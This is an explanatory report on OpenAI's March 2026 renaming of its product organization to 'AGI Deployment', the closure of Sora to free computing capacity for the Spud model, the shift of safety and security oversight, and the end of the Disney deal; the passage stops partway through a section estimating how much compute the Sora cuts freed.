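# OpenAI's March 2026 renaming of its product organization to "AGI Deployment" and its shift of computing capacity to the Spud model

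## What OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began as a research lab and now sells AI products and builds the computing infrastructure behind them. On Tuesday 24 March 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company had finished the first and broadest stage of training its next major AI model, codenamed Spud. In the same message, the March memo, he said that the company's product organization would be renamed "AGI Deployment" and that OpenAI would close Sora, its video-generation products. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which loosely means AI able to do most of the valuable work that people can do. Closing Sora would free computing capacity, or "compute", which consists mainly of AI chips and the time available on them.

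Fidji Simo ran the product organization as CEO of Applications. Altman hired her in May 2025 from Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, after she had spent a year on OpenAI's board. In a message that OpenAI (2025) published at the time, Altman said Applications would bring together the company's business and operations staff, who were responsible for deciding "how our research reaches and benefits the world". Applications was one of the company's three pillars, alongside Research and Compute. Simo went on medical leave soon after the renaming and announced in July 2026 that she would move to a part-time advisory role, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026).

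A week before the announcement, Simo had told staff that OpenAI was pausing its "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), which cited a CNBC report. That week the company also told employees about a planned desktop "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the Atlas web browser. Both moves were responses to competition from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, whose coding tools were winning over software engineers and business customers.

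### How the memo became known

The full text of the memo does not appear to be public. Its wording is known only from the fragments that reporters quoted, and the order of Altman's points is unknown.

Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati gave the fullest account in The Information, a subscription technology news site. Parekh's *AI*, a newsletter post written in response, quotes long passages of their article, including most of the known quotations. Alex Heath gave a shorter account in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Sources that he wrote after spending part of the day at OpenAI's headquarters. Two of his quotations match The Information's word for word, perhaps because both had seen the text, though Heath could have taken the phrases from the earlier article.

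The Wall Street Journal independently reported the Sora decision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* quotes the Journal's Berber Jin, who wrote that Altman had told staff in writing that the company would wind down the products built on its video models.

Much of the remaining coverage relies on these three. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* had its own statement from an OpenAI spokesperson about Sora's researchers, but credited The Information for the news about Spud. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it's pulling the plug on Sora* (2026) repeated the Journal's reporting. A dozen articles that agree about the memo are probably based on only two or three original reports.

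The accounts differ slightly on how staff heard the news and when the reorganization happened. The Information called Altman's message a memo, SiliconANGLE called it an email, and Axios wrote that staff heard the news at a meeting. Altman may have both written and spoken to staff. Heath's newsletter, dated 25 March, says the reorganization happened "today", while The Information, the Journal and Axios put it on Tuesday the 24th.

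People at OpenAI later publicly confirmed several of the main points. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, discussed Spud by name in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Axios still called Simo "CEO of applications" on 25 March, but by 3 April its article *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) used the new title, "head of AGI deployment".

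### What Altman told staff

The Information and Heath both covered five matters. Altman's own words make up only a small part of what they relayed:

| Subject | Altman's quoted words | Reporters' paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Spud | "very strong model"; "a few weeks"; "really accelerate the economy" | Pretraining was complete |
| Simo's organization | "AGI Deployment" | The name would apply to the product organization |
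| Sora | The research team would "prioritize longer-term world simulation research" | The app and developer interface would close, and ChatGPT would not get video; this would free capacity to run Spud |
| Reporting lines | None | Safety would move under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security under Brockman |
| Altman's own work | "building datacenters at unprecedented scale" | He would also concentrate on raising capital and on supply chains |

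Altman told staff that the company expected to have Spud, a strong model, within weeks, and that "the team" believed it could speed up the economy. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* omitted from its summary that this was the team's belief and stated flatly that the model could do so. The published fragments contain no test results or estimates of the economic effect. Altman also said that "things are moving faster than many of us expected", but gave no figure.

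Reporters had little to quote about the renaming beyond the name itself, and they differed on how much of the company it covered. The Information wrote of Simo's "product organization". Heath described Simo as CEO of AGI Deployment, "or essentially everything else", meaning whatever did not fall under research, scaling or Altman's own work, which is much more of the company than the product organization.

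OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, a system must work largely without supervision and do better than people at most paid work. The Information used a looser definition to explain the name "AGI Deployment", describing AGI as AI roughly on a par with humans. A system could meet that definition and still fall short of the Charter's.

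OpenAI had already paired "AGI" with "deployment" in its Charter, which promises to use any influence it gains over "AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all. There the phrase refers to the future release of a technology that did not yet exist. In March 2026 OpenAI gave a similar phrase as a name to a department with existing products to sell. In the published fragments, Altman does not explain the choice or call Spud AGI.

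OpenAI publicly announced the end of Sora the same day. It first posted that it was saying goodbye to Sora, then changed this to "the Sora app" about an hour later, as Pixel Envy noticed. The decision the Journal had described was broader and also covered the version for developers and the video features planned for ChatGPT. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) linked the researchers' turn to world simulation with growing demand for compute. World simulation means building models that learn how physical surroundings behave, which OpenAI hoped to use in robotics. The product was no longer available by 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here*.

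Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security to have time for money and infrastructure. He did not specify what he meant by supply chains. According to a passage from The Information that Parekh reproduces, OpenAI had been designing its own server chips and discussing deals for its own data centers and power sources, though it had lately shifted towards renting more cloud servers. All of these are ways to get more compute, and the shortage of compute is also a theme in what Altman told staff about Sora and Spud.

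### From pretraining to inference

The freed capacity could be used for the work that Spud still needed. A model of this kind goes through several stages before the public can use it, and each stage uses chips.

The first stage is pretraining. Engineers feed enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network, which repeatedly predicts the next small piece. After each batch, the training software adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the errors. A large run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The result, called a base model, encodes a great deal of information about language and the world but is not yet a dependable assistant. Spud had completed this stage. Brockman told Kantrowitz to think of Spud as "a new base" and said that perhaps two years' worth of research was coming to fruition in it.

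Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Brockman divided this work into two stages. The first is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in many different settings and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. This stage can take a lot of compute because the model has to produce many attempts at each problem before it can learn from them. The second stage deals with what he called the "last mile" of behavior and usability. Brockman used "post-training" only for the second stage, though many people in the field use it for both.

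Testing overlaps with post-training. Staff measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and ways to misuse it, and send it back for more training if they find faults. After release, the company runs the finished model to answer users, which is called inference. Unlike pretraining, inference continues for as long as the product exists, and its cost rises with the number of users and the length of their tasks. An agent that spends an hour on a programming job may use far more chip time than a chatbot answering a short question.

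A company like OpenAI serves one model to customers while post-training the next and preparing to pretrain another. Heath described the company as trading off compute between research, product launches and inference, so that chips used to make Sora clips were unavailable to Codex and the products for businesses. The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, because big training runs need very large numbers of them wired closely together, while inference can run on smaller groups. But a company can shift much of its capacity from one use to another, so extra compute for one team is likely to leave another with less than it had planned to use.

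*The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), the Journal's longer account of the closure, reported that OpenAI researchers could see on an internal dashboard how chips were divided between groups, and that Sora's share surprised some of them. Brockman ranked a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its user above all other uses, and said that OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those two. He had an interest in making demand sound strong, since the company was raising money to build data centers, but Axios also described a shortage of processing power at all the leading AI companies.

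### Why the capacity was not for Spud's pretraining

Altman announced the closure of Sora and the completion of Spud's pretraining in the same message. Any computing capacity the closure freed therefore came too late for pretraining, although the coverage can give the impression that OpenAI closed Sora to get chips for that stage.

The wording of the reports helps to explain the mistake. The Information wrote that winding down Sora would free resources "to run Spud". That was the reporters' paraphrase, and "run" is ambiguous, because engineers speak of a "training run" as well as of running a finished model for users. The Decoder shortened the phrase to capacity "for Spud and other priorities", which could mean any stage. The Journal reported that OpenAI was weeks from finishing work on the model, which might suggest to a newcomer that the main training was still under way, but the remaining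 work was post-training and testing.

Jin and Toonkel wrote that OpenAI needed the resources to power the coding and enterprise products that would run on Spud, a point Futurism's *Slopped Out* repeated correctly. Altman's later public explanation is consistent with this. In remarks quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*, he said that OpenAI had to "concentrate our compute", along with its product capacity, on a coming generation of automated researchers and companies.

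The best-supported reading is that OpenAI wanted the capacity mainly for inference, to serve products built on the new model. Some of it may also have gone to Spud's post-training and testing, which were unfinished on 24 March, but the published accounts give no breakdown. The Information reported that employees had complained that Sora was a drag on the company's computing resources. If Sora was using chips while Spud was in pretraining, it may well have slowed that work.

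## How responsibilities moved when Applications became AGI Deployment

The March memo reassigned two functions, safety and security, and neither went to Simo. Her organization got a new name, but published accounts describe no team, budget or power that came with it. In 2025, Altman had already given her most of what she ran in March 2026.

### What Simo took over in 2025

Altman announced the creation of Applications on 7 May 2025, sooner than he had planned because the news had leaked. In the message that OpenAI published, he said that Simo would run Applications and report to him. The other two pillars, Research and Compute, would continue to report to him directly, as would Safety Systems, the group responsible for keeping OpenAI's models from causing harm. Altman said he would now give more attention to Research, Compute and Safety Systems.

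Altman built Applications out of existing teams. He wanted Simo to help the company's "traditional" functions grow, and said he would stay closely involved in important decisions. Kahn (2025) wrote in Fortune that the division would include all of OpenAI's products and business operations. The Information reported that Altman would keep the research and infrastructure teams and leave "much of the rest of the company" to Simo. Two people who had discussed his hiring plans with him said he had little interest in running all of it. In an August 2025 interview for The Verge's *The power shift inside OpenAI*, Altman said that OpenAI amounted to four companies, that he could not run four, and that it was an "open question" whether he could run one.

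Simo started work on 18 August. OpenAI had not yet settled the reporting lines, but according to *The power shift inside OpenAI* she was likely to oversee most of the company's roughly 3,000 employees. Her expected reports were:

- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer
- Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer
- Kevin Weil, the chief product officer
- Srinivas Narayanan, the head of software engineering
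- the heads of marketing, policy, legal and human resources

Altman's other direct reports would be Brockman, who ran "scaling", OpenAI's term for building out computing infrastructure; Chen; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; Peter Welinder, who ran consumer hardware; and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety.

Some of this changed within weeks. On 2 September OpenAI announced it was buying Statsig, whose software lets companies test versions of a product on different groups of users. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, became chief technology officer of Applications. According to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), he would report to Simo and run product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex. Field reported in *OpenAI starts building out its app team* that Weil moved to research to start a science team. Weil's former product staff, including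 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, began reporting directly to Simo. Narayanan took charge of technology for business customers, under Lightcap. In December OpenAI hired Denise Dresser, the chief executive of Slack, to run revenue (OpenAI, 2025).

Friar, the chief financial officer, had reported to Simo since August 2025, according to *Things are getting weird on OpenAI's leadership team* (Nusca, 2026). This was the most unusual part of the arrangement, because a chief financial officer normally reports to the chief executive. It gave Simo a good part of a chief executive's ordinary job seven months before her title changed.

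### Reporting lines before and after the memo

The table shows which executive was responsible for each function just before and just after the memo. Chen, Brockman and Simo had all been reporting to Altman.

| Function | Before 24 March 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Chen | Chen |
| Scaling | Brockman | Brockman |
| Safety | Altman | Chen |
| Security | Altman | Brockman |
| ChatGPT and Codex products | Simo | Simo |
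| Sales and operations | Simo | Simo |
| Marketing | Simo | Simo |
| Finance | Simo | Simo |

The best evidence for Simo's rows in the last column is the memo she sent to staff on 3 April, ten days after the renaming, to announce her medical leave. Field printed the full text in *OpenAI's AGI boss is taking a leave of absence*. Simo promised three updates "in the AGI Deployment org", then discussed the chief operating officer's job, the commercial teams, marketing and product. Three days later, Nusca wrote that Friar still reported to Simo, though he used Simo's old title. AGI Deployment was therefore much wider than the "product organization" in The Information's report, and still contained the business functions that Altman had put into Applications.

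The position of Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is less clear. The list of Simo's expected reports in August 2025 included the leaders of policy and legal. In her April memo, however, Simo moved OpenAI's work with governments from Lightcap's area to "our Strategy org", which could have been part of AGI Deployment or a separate organization. Kwon shared her business duties with Friar and Dresser during her leave, but that does not prove he had been reporting to her, since Brockman, who took over product, certainly had not.

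### Whether Simo's job changed

Simo's title changed from CEO of Applications to CEO of AGI Deployment. Reuters later said the change reflected what OpenAI's executives were focusing on, including robotics, AGI and the superapp. Reuters did not describe any new authority.

Simo does not appear to have gained teams in March. Heath described her new remit as "essentially everything else", but The Information had defined her job in almost the same way in May 2025. Any new teams would have had to come from research, scaling or Altman himself, and the only transfers in Heath's account, or in the passages of The Information's report that Parekh reproduces, went from Altman to Chen and Brockman. "Everything else" was also a slight exaggeration, because consumer hardware was on Altman's side of the company in August 2025 and neither account mentions it moving to Simo.

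Estimates of the organization's size fit this reading, but they are too imprecise to settle the matter because they might not reveal a small transfer. In August 2025, Simo was about to oversee most of the staff. In July 2026, *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) put her share at more than half of the workforce.

Nobody has published a budget for the organization under either name. Simo's side of the company did stand to gain compute, OpenAI's scarcest resource, since the capacity from Sora would help run coding and business products. But Sora was also a product, so if Applications still held all of OpenAI's products, as Kahn had described it, much of that capacity was moving from one part of Simo's organization to another. Seven weeks earlier, according to Heath, Simo had said in an interview that Sora was "really nailing creation" and hinted that its video generation would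 come to ChatGPT.

The argument that Simo's influence grew informally is stronger. The AI Daily Brief's *Work AGI is the Only AGI that Matters* (2026), a commentary published the day after the memo, argued that she was "effectively in the driver's seat" because Altman was stepping back from day-to-day commercial strategy. An executive may well get more freedom when her boss is busy raising money and building data centers. But Altman had already handed over most of the commercial side the previous summer, and the responsibilities he gave up in March were safety and security. Simo went on leave so soon afterwards that any difference hardly had time to show.

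In *Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI*, Hinchliffe (2026) argued that Simo's job had quickly become much bigger than its original title implied. Her examples include advertising in ChatGPT, the health version of ChatGPT, the superapp and the purchase of the talk show TBPN. All but the last were under way before the renaming, and all fall within the products and business operations that Simo was hired to run. Her remit was already broad, and her energetic use of it may have made "Applications" seem too narrow a title.

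The reporting lines also do not fully reflect who made decisions. Altman told staff in March that he would concentrate on raising capital, yet the finance department reported to Simo. Nusca relayed The Information's report that Altman had excluded Friar from key financial meetings, including one on a subject she had discussed with the others. On that evidence, Simo's formal control of finance did not give her organization control over how OpenAI raised money.

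The organization that Simo described in April looks very much like the one she had assembled by December, so the renaming probably did not change its responsibilities. A few teams may have been transferred without being reported, and the organization may have gained some freedom in practice.

### Safety and security

The safety team studies how models behave, including whether they will help someone do serious damage, and builds protections against that. The security team protects the company's systems, including the models themselves, from intrusion and theft.

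Altman said he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security because he needed the time for money and infrastructure, The Information reported. This does not explain why safety went to research or security to scaling, and the published parts of the memo give no reason for either. Handing over safety also reversed his position of May 2025, when he presented Simo's appointment as a way to free him for Research, Compute and Safety Systems. Less than eleven months later, he gave up safety to make more time for compute.

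The change put Chen between Heidecke, the head of safety, and the chief executive. Chen already oversaw the development of OpenAI's models, and now also oversaw the people whose findings might be a reason to delay one. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* objected at the time that safety should have had an independent oversight role instead of being subordinate to research. The article is a weak source, and it cites critics who discuss what a "CRO" traditionally does about "downside exposure", which describes a chief risk officer, whereas Chen was the chief research officer. But the conflict of interest does not depend on that mistake.

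The timing gave critics more reason to worry. OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and the team's leader, Josh Achiam, had become "chief futurist", according to Gizmodo. Gizmodo considered the team the successor to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had also dissolved. Spud's release was expected within weeks, so the new arrangement took effect while the model still needed safety testing. It is unclear from the accounts of the memo whether the change affected those tests.

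Safety had not been independent under Altman either. As chief executive he was responsible for launches, revenue and fundraising, so any warning from Heidecke went to someone with strong reasons to ship. The change mainly affected who would first weigh such a warning against a deadline. OpenAI also had a separate check, at least formally, in a committee its board set up in 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions. Altman left that committee the same year, and neither Heath nor The Information connected it with the March changes.

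Putting safety inside research also has a practical rationale. Safety staff need to examine models before they are finished, and much of what makes a model refuse a dangerous request comes from post-training, which researchers carry out. A team in the same organization may learn of problems earlier and get changes made more easily. Whether this is worth the loss of a direct line to the chief executive depends on how often safety staff need to overrule researchers and how often they need to work with them. OpenAI continued in this direction in July 2026, when Chen placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

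Simo probably kept some protective work. When Raji joined Applications, OpenAI listed "Integrity" among his responsibilities, which at technology companies generally means handling fraud and abuse on their products. None of the reports on the memo mentions that work moving to Chen.

Security drew less comment. Brockman's organization was a reasonable place for it, since the data centers hold the models that the security team has to protect. But the arrangement had a similar drawback to the one for safety, because Brockman now had to build computing capacity as fast as possible while also being responsible for precautions that could slow that work.

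## Which projects lost computing capacity

Sora was the only product that reporters described as losing compute in March 2026. OpenAI dropped four video projects: the consumer app and its website, the API that let other companies' software use the Sora models, a video feature planned for ChatGPT, and a new video model that researchers were about to train. Only the app and the API were using chips on 24 March, though the ChatGPT feature and the new model would have needed them later.

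| Project | What it needed chips for | Reported reason for the cut | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| App and website | Making clips for the public | Drag on compute; falling use | 26 April 2026 |
| Developer interface | Making clips for other companies' software | No separate reason | 24 September 2026 (scheduled date) |
| Video in ChatGPT | Making clips for ChatGPT users | No separate reason | Dropped by 24 March, before launch |
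| New video model | Training | Cost | Cancelled before training began; date unknown |

### The app and the developer interface

The Sora app and interface used chips for inference. A user typed a description and got a ten-second clip a few minutes later, according to Jin and Toonkel in the Journal. Video generators like Sora typically start from random noise and refine the whole clip over many passes, so that objects and movements stay consistent between frames. This takes far more computation than a chatbot's short written answer. Playing a finished clip needs only storage and bandwidth, so Sora's use of AI chips depended far more on how many clips people made than on how many they watched.

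OpenAI released the app on 30 September 2025 with a feed that resembled TikTok's. It reached the top of Apple's App Store within about a week, although new users needed an invitation. Jin and Toonkel cited estimates from Similarweb, a web and app analytics company, that the app had roughly a million users at its peak soon after launch and later fewer than 500,000. Axios, citing TechCrunch, reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January.

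Sora may have lost some of its users because OpenAI could not spare the computing capacity to serve them. Interest fell as users ran into limits on the number and kinds of videos they could make, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to add Sora video generation to ChatGPT*. Some limits on content followed complaints, such as the one from Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate that led OpenAI to remove his likeness, but a cap on the number of videos also reduces the computing capacity Sora needs.

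The developer interface, which let programs generate clips from text descriptions without the Sora app, had been open since 6 October 2025, according to TechInformed. None of the reports gives a separate reason for closing it. One practical reason is that OpenAI would otherwise have had to keep the Sora 2 models running for developers alone. OpenAI normally recommends a newer model as a replacement in *Deprecations*, its web page listing the models it is retiring. It recommended no replacement for Sora 2, which suggests that it was leaving video generation altogether, at least for a while.

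### Video in ChatGPT and the new model

Two weeks before the memo, OpenAI was still planning to expand Sora. On 10 March, Reuters' *OpenAI plans to launch its Sora video tool in ChatGPT* cited a report from The Information that the launch would come soon. According to Engadget, the separate app would also stay open. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, and video might help it reach a billion.

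A launch on that scale could have needed far more chips than the app was using. If 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users had tried the feature, it would have had nine million users, at least 18 times as many as the app still had. OpenAI could have limited demand by restricting video to paying customers or allowing each user only a few clips. The ChatGPT plan still helps explain why executives would worry about the cost of an app whose own audience was shrinking.

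Jin and Toonkel wrote that OpenAI first planned to keep selling video through ChatGPT while pulling back from Sora elsewhere, then decided to cut Sora completely. OpenAI still planned to bring video into ChatGPT in mid-March, when the Journal first reported on the company's change of direction, but Altman had ruled that out by 24 March.

The training run is the least documented of the four cuts. Jin and Toonkel reported that the Sora researchers were about to start training a new model to power video in ChatGPT, and that OpenAI cancelled the run after working out what it would cost. Video models cost much more to create than language models because they have to learn how whole scenes look and move. The Journal does not say how many chips the run would have used, or for how long. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarizes the investigation, mentions cancelled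 "training runs", but the Journal described only one.

A model that had not begun training could hardly have been ready for a launch "soon", so OpenAI probably meant to start with the existing Sora 2 and replace it later, though neither report makes this clear.

Unlike the other cuts, cancelling the video model's training run freed capacity on a large training cluster, which could also be used for Spud's post-training or for pretraining a later model. Nobody has reported which team got those chips.

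### When the capacity came free

In its farewell post on 24 March, the Sora team promised to announce closing dates later. OpenAI's user help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* confirms that the app and website closed on 26 April and gives 24 September as the closing date for the developer interface. OpenAI gives the same September date on its page for developers, where it says it notified them on 24 March.

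OpenAI could therefore reassign chips in at least three stages:

- **By 24 March:** the chips it had been planning to use for the new model and for video in ChatGPT
- **26 April:** the chips that served the app and website, nearly five weeks after the memo
- **24 September:** the chips that served developers, six months after the memo

Lessin (2026) wrote in *Editor's Pick*, a newsletter by the founder of The Information, that Altman was winding Sora down to free the computing power required to launch Spud. The shutdown timetable only partly fits that purpose. Altman had told staff to expect the model in a few weeks, so the app would close at about the right time. But the interface was due to stay open for another five months. The computing power it used would be freed too late for the launch, though it could still help OpenAI serve the model afterwards.

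The interface probably has a later date because OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. It made no such promise to people who used the app. Developers, who need time to change the products they build on these models, got exactly six months.

The closing dates are also only the latest points at which chips would have become available. Customers tend to leave a product once they know it is ending, and OpenAI could have lowered the limits on clips before then, though there are no reports that it did. But some chips stayed in use until the last day, because a company has to keep a model loaded for as long as it accepts any requests. OpenAI also says that developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but it has not said whether any Sora customer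 did.

Customers with unused credits for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, could spend them on Codex, its programming tool, according to the help page. OpenAI also wanted to use more of its chips for programming.

OpenAI's withdrawal from video may be temporary. In October 2026 The Information published *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, which described Sora's closure as part of a wider cull of "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity. It noted that xAI and Google had continued working on video.

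### What the Sora researchers moved to

The Sora team was already researching world simulation before its move to world simulation for robotics. The researchers belonged to a group called the world simulation team, led by Aditya Ramesh, and OpenAI wrote when it launched Sora 2 that the team was focused on training models with better world simulation. In March, a spokesperson told Axios that the team would "continue" this research. The team did lose its product and the job of making video for the public.

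World simulation also needs chips. A robot has to predict what will happen when it pushes a cup or opens a door, and a model can learn some of this from large amounts of video. In its launch post, OpenAI called training on such data a major milestone for the research. The team must therefore have kept some compute after March, so OpenAI could reassign only part of what Sora had been using. The published accounts do not include the amount the team kept.

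Bill Peebles, the team's best-known leader, had started Sora with Tim Brooks and later oversaw the app. He left, and by September 2026 he was founding a company with the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. The company planned to train its own video models and sell them to filmmakers.

### Why OpenAI chose Sora

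Simo had warned staff about side quests at a company-wide meeting. News of the speech came out on Monday 16 March, but The Information placed the speech in the previous week, when it had reported the plan to put Sora into ChatGPT.

Simo said, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, which summarized the Journal's report. She wanted OpenAI to get productivity right, especially for businesses. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI was behaving as if it faced a "code red". In the published quotations, she did not name any project that would close. Altman and Chen were still deciding which work mattered least, and employees would learn the results within a few weeks, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus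 toward coding and enterprise*.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic concentrated on coding and business customers and stayed out of audio, image and video generation, so it had no video product competing with its coding tools for chips. Its coding agent, Claude Code, and its assistant for office work, Cowork, had made it the usual choice for many companies. Jin and Toonkel wrote that OpenAI fell further behind in early 2026, when new releases from Anthropic briefly set off a stock market sell-off because investors feared AI could replace traditional software. OpenAI then decided it had to put more resources into similar tools and began looking for work to cut back. Simo wrote on X that OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, had more than two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January.

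Sora was an easy project to take chips from, mainly because it lost money and did little for the rest of OpenAI. Competition in coding explains why OpenAI wanted chips for other products, but not why it took them from Sora, since Google and xAI faced the same rival and kept making video. Researchers who saw Sora's share of chips on the internal dashboard were surprised because video tools brought in little revenue and did not improve the company's language models. A better language model can improve ChatGPT, Codex and the business products all at once. Sora's researchers worked separately from the language model teams, and so privately that some former employees called the project a startup within a startup.

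The dashboard may have contributed to employees' complaints about Sora, but Jin and Toonkel did not write that it led to the closure. They wrote that executives were watching spending more closely ahead of a stock-market listing and did not like what they saw when they looked at the product.

Sora may have received so much computing capacity partly because OpenAI feared losing Peebles. Meta tried to hire him in the spring of 2025, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI gave him a raise to stay. Soon afterwards his responsibilities grew to include training a new video model and creating the app. The Journal did not report that OpenAI promised him chips, so the connection is only plausible. Altman was also enthusiastic about Sora, and had compared the company's many launches in 2025 to "betting on a series of startups". Current and former employees told the Journal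 that this approach had left OpenAI without a clear focus, and that managers often moved compute between teams at short notice.

When OpenAI showed the Sora app to employees in September 2025, some thought a social app designed to hold people's attention would hurt the company's brand, and others worried about the safety of letting the public make realistic videos. Neither concern is among the reported reasons for the closure. Pixel Envy argued that there were good ethical reasons to give up Sora, but that OpenAI was doing so because of its expense.

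It is uncertain who made the final decision to close Sora. Daring Fireball's *Shocking No One, Fidji Simo, Would-Be Usurper, Is Out at OpenAI* (2026) quotes a July 2026 passage from the Journal that credits Simo with cutting side projects such as Sora. But Altman and Chen were reviewing projects in March, and Altman announced the result. Simo had also praised Sora in an interview in early February. She probably did more than anyone to persuade staff that OpenAI had to narrow its work, but closing Sora needed at least Altman's agreement.

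Although Sora was one of OpenAI's most visible products, its team belonged to the research department, which reported to Chen. Simo would therefore have had difficulty closing it on her own authority. The team's chips also came from outside her organization, so her side of the company probably gained capacity from the closure, though it is unclear whether OpenAI counted the chips that served the app as part of the research team's share.

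Many people working on Sora do not seem to have known what was coming. OpenAI added longer clips and higher resolution to the developer interface on 12 March. The next day it removed the original Sora for American users, though this may have been an ordinary retirement, since Sora 2 had replaced it. OpenAI added a video editor on 19 March and published a post about Sora's safety standards on 23 March. Either executives decided very late or they told few people. Jin and Toonkel wrote that OpenAI was already looking for ways to pull back while it was testing a version of Sora for businesses, so some executives must have had doubts for weeks.

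Altman wrote in a note to employees that he was encouraged by their willingness to make "difficult trade-offs" for the good of the company. The phrase may come from the March memo, but the Journal did not identify the note.

### The end of the Disney agreement

The closure ended OpenAI's partnership with Disney, its most prominent in entertainment. In December 2025, Disney had agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora, become a major OpenAI customer and invest $1 billion in the company. Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, said in February that short videos made with Sora would soon appear on Disney+.

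OpenAI and Disney had also been preparing a version of Sora for use inside Disney. OpenAI began testing it with safeguards in the weeks before the memo, and Disney hoped to introduce it in the spring. Selected executives would have used it for marketing campaigns and special effects without giving OpenAI access to the work. This fifth use of Sora ended with the others, though a pilot for a few companies is unlikely to have used many chips.

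Disney's staff had almost no warning. On the evening of Monday 23 March, teams from Disney and OpenAI met to work on a Sora project, and half an hour after the meeting the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora. A person familiar with the matter called it "a big rug-pull", CGTN (2026) reported. Jin and Toonkel wrote that many Disney executives found out less than an hour before the public announcement on Tuesday. Altman later said that he had told Iger and Iger's successor, Josh D'Amaro, in advance, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. These accounts can all be true if Iger and D'Amaro heard first and the news spread slowly within Disney.

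Disney then dropped the investment. The Information, citing one person familiar with the situation, attributed this to Sora's closure, and none of the reports suggests that trouble with Disney caused the closure. The agreement had never been final. OpenAI had announced it as subject to further negotiation and approval by both companies' boards, according to Ars Technica's *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans*. No money had changed hands, so OpenAI lost a promised investment and a customer but had nothing to repay.

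OpenAI could replace the $1 billion Disney had offered more easily than it could find more chips. According to Parekh, Friar had raised another $10 billion from investors at about the same time. Building data centers takes much longer than raising money. Even with Disney's investment, Sora would have kept using chips that OpenAI wanted for other products that spring.

The Journal called OpenAI and Disney's relationship "effectively dormant" and reported that Disney was talking to more than a dozen other partners about AI tools. But Altman said a few days later that he and Disney were still discussing ways to work together. He had a reason to play down the damage, because OpenAI was trying to win large companies as customers and had just surprised one of the largest. Disney said publicly that it respected the decision.

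### Shopping and sexual content in ChatGPT

OpenAI also backed away from two other plans around this time. Articles about its new focus often mention them alongside Sora, but neither change was reported as a transfer of compute.

Instant Checkout let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. The Information reported in early March that OpenAI had retreated from its plan for shopping in the app, about two weeks before news of Simo's speech broke. Simo had been skeptical of the feature. Dropping it was part of the same effort to narrow the company's work, but would have freed mainly engineers and managers, because payments and orders run on ordinary servers and a shopper who asks ChatGPT to compare two pairs of shoes uses about the same amount of inference whether or not they buy them there.

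OpenAI also indefinitely paused its plan to let ChatGPT write erotica, reportedly after staff and investors raised concerns. The feature had not launched, so pausing it freed no chips for other work. It might have increased demand later by attracting new users or lengthening conversations, but the stated objections were to the content and its effect on the company. In an April article, The Information listed Sora, Instant Checkout and the erotica plan together, but mentioned computing resources only in connection with Sora.

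OpenAI kept other projects from the Journal's list of 2025 launches that had stretched the company. Altman quickly denied rumors that it would close its hardware operation, and the Atlas browser was to become part of the superapp. In early April, Simo added a side project by buying TBPN, a talk show that needs hardly any AI chips.

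## How much computing capacity the cuts freed

Closing Sora probably freed 1% to 2% of the compute OpenAI was using in March 2026, equivalent to roughly 17,000 to 33,000 AI chips. OpenAI is not known to have published a figure. The estimate above starts from two public numbers, a loss of about $1 million a day and a cost of about $15 million a day, and the choice between them affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

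### Two figures for what Sora cost

Jin and Toonkel gave the lower figure in the Journal on 29 March, reporting that Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day. They attributed it to one person familiar with the matter and did not say which expenses it included or what period it covered.

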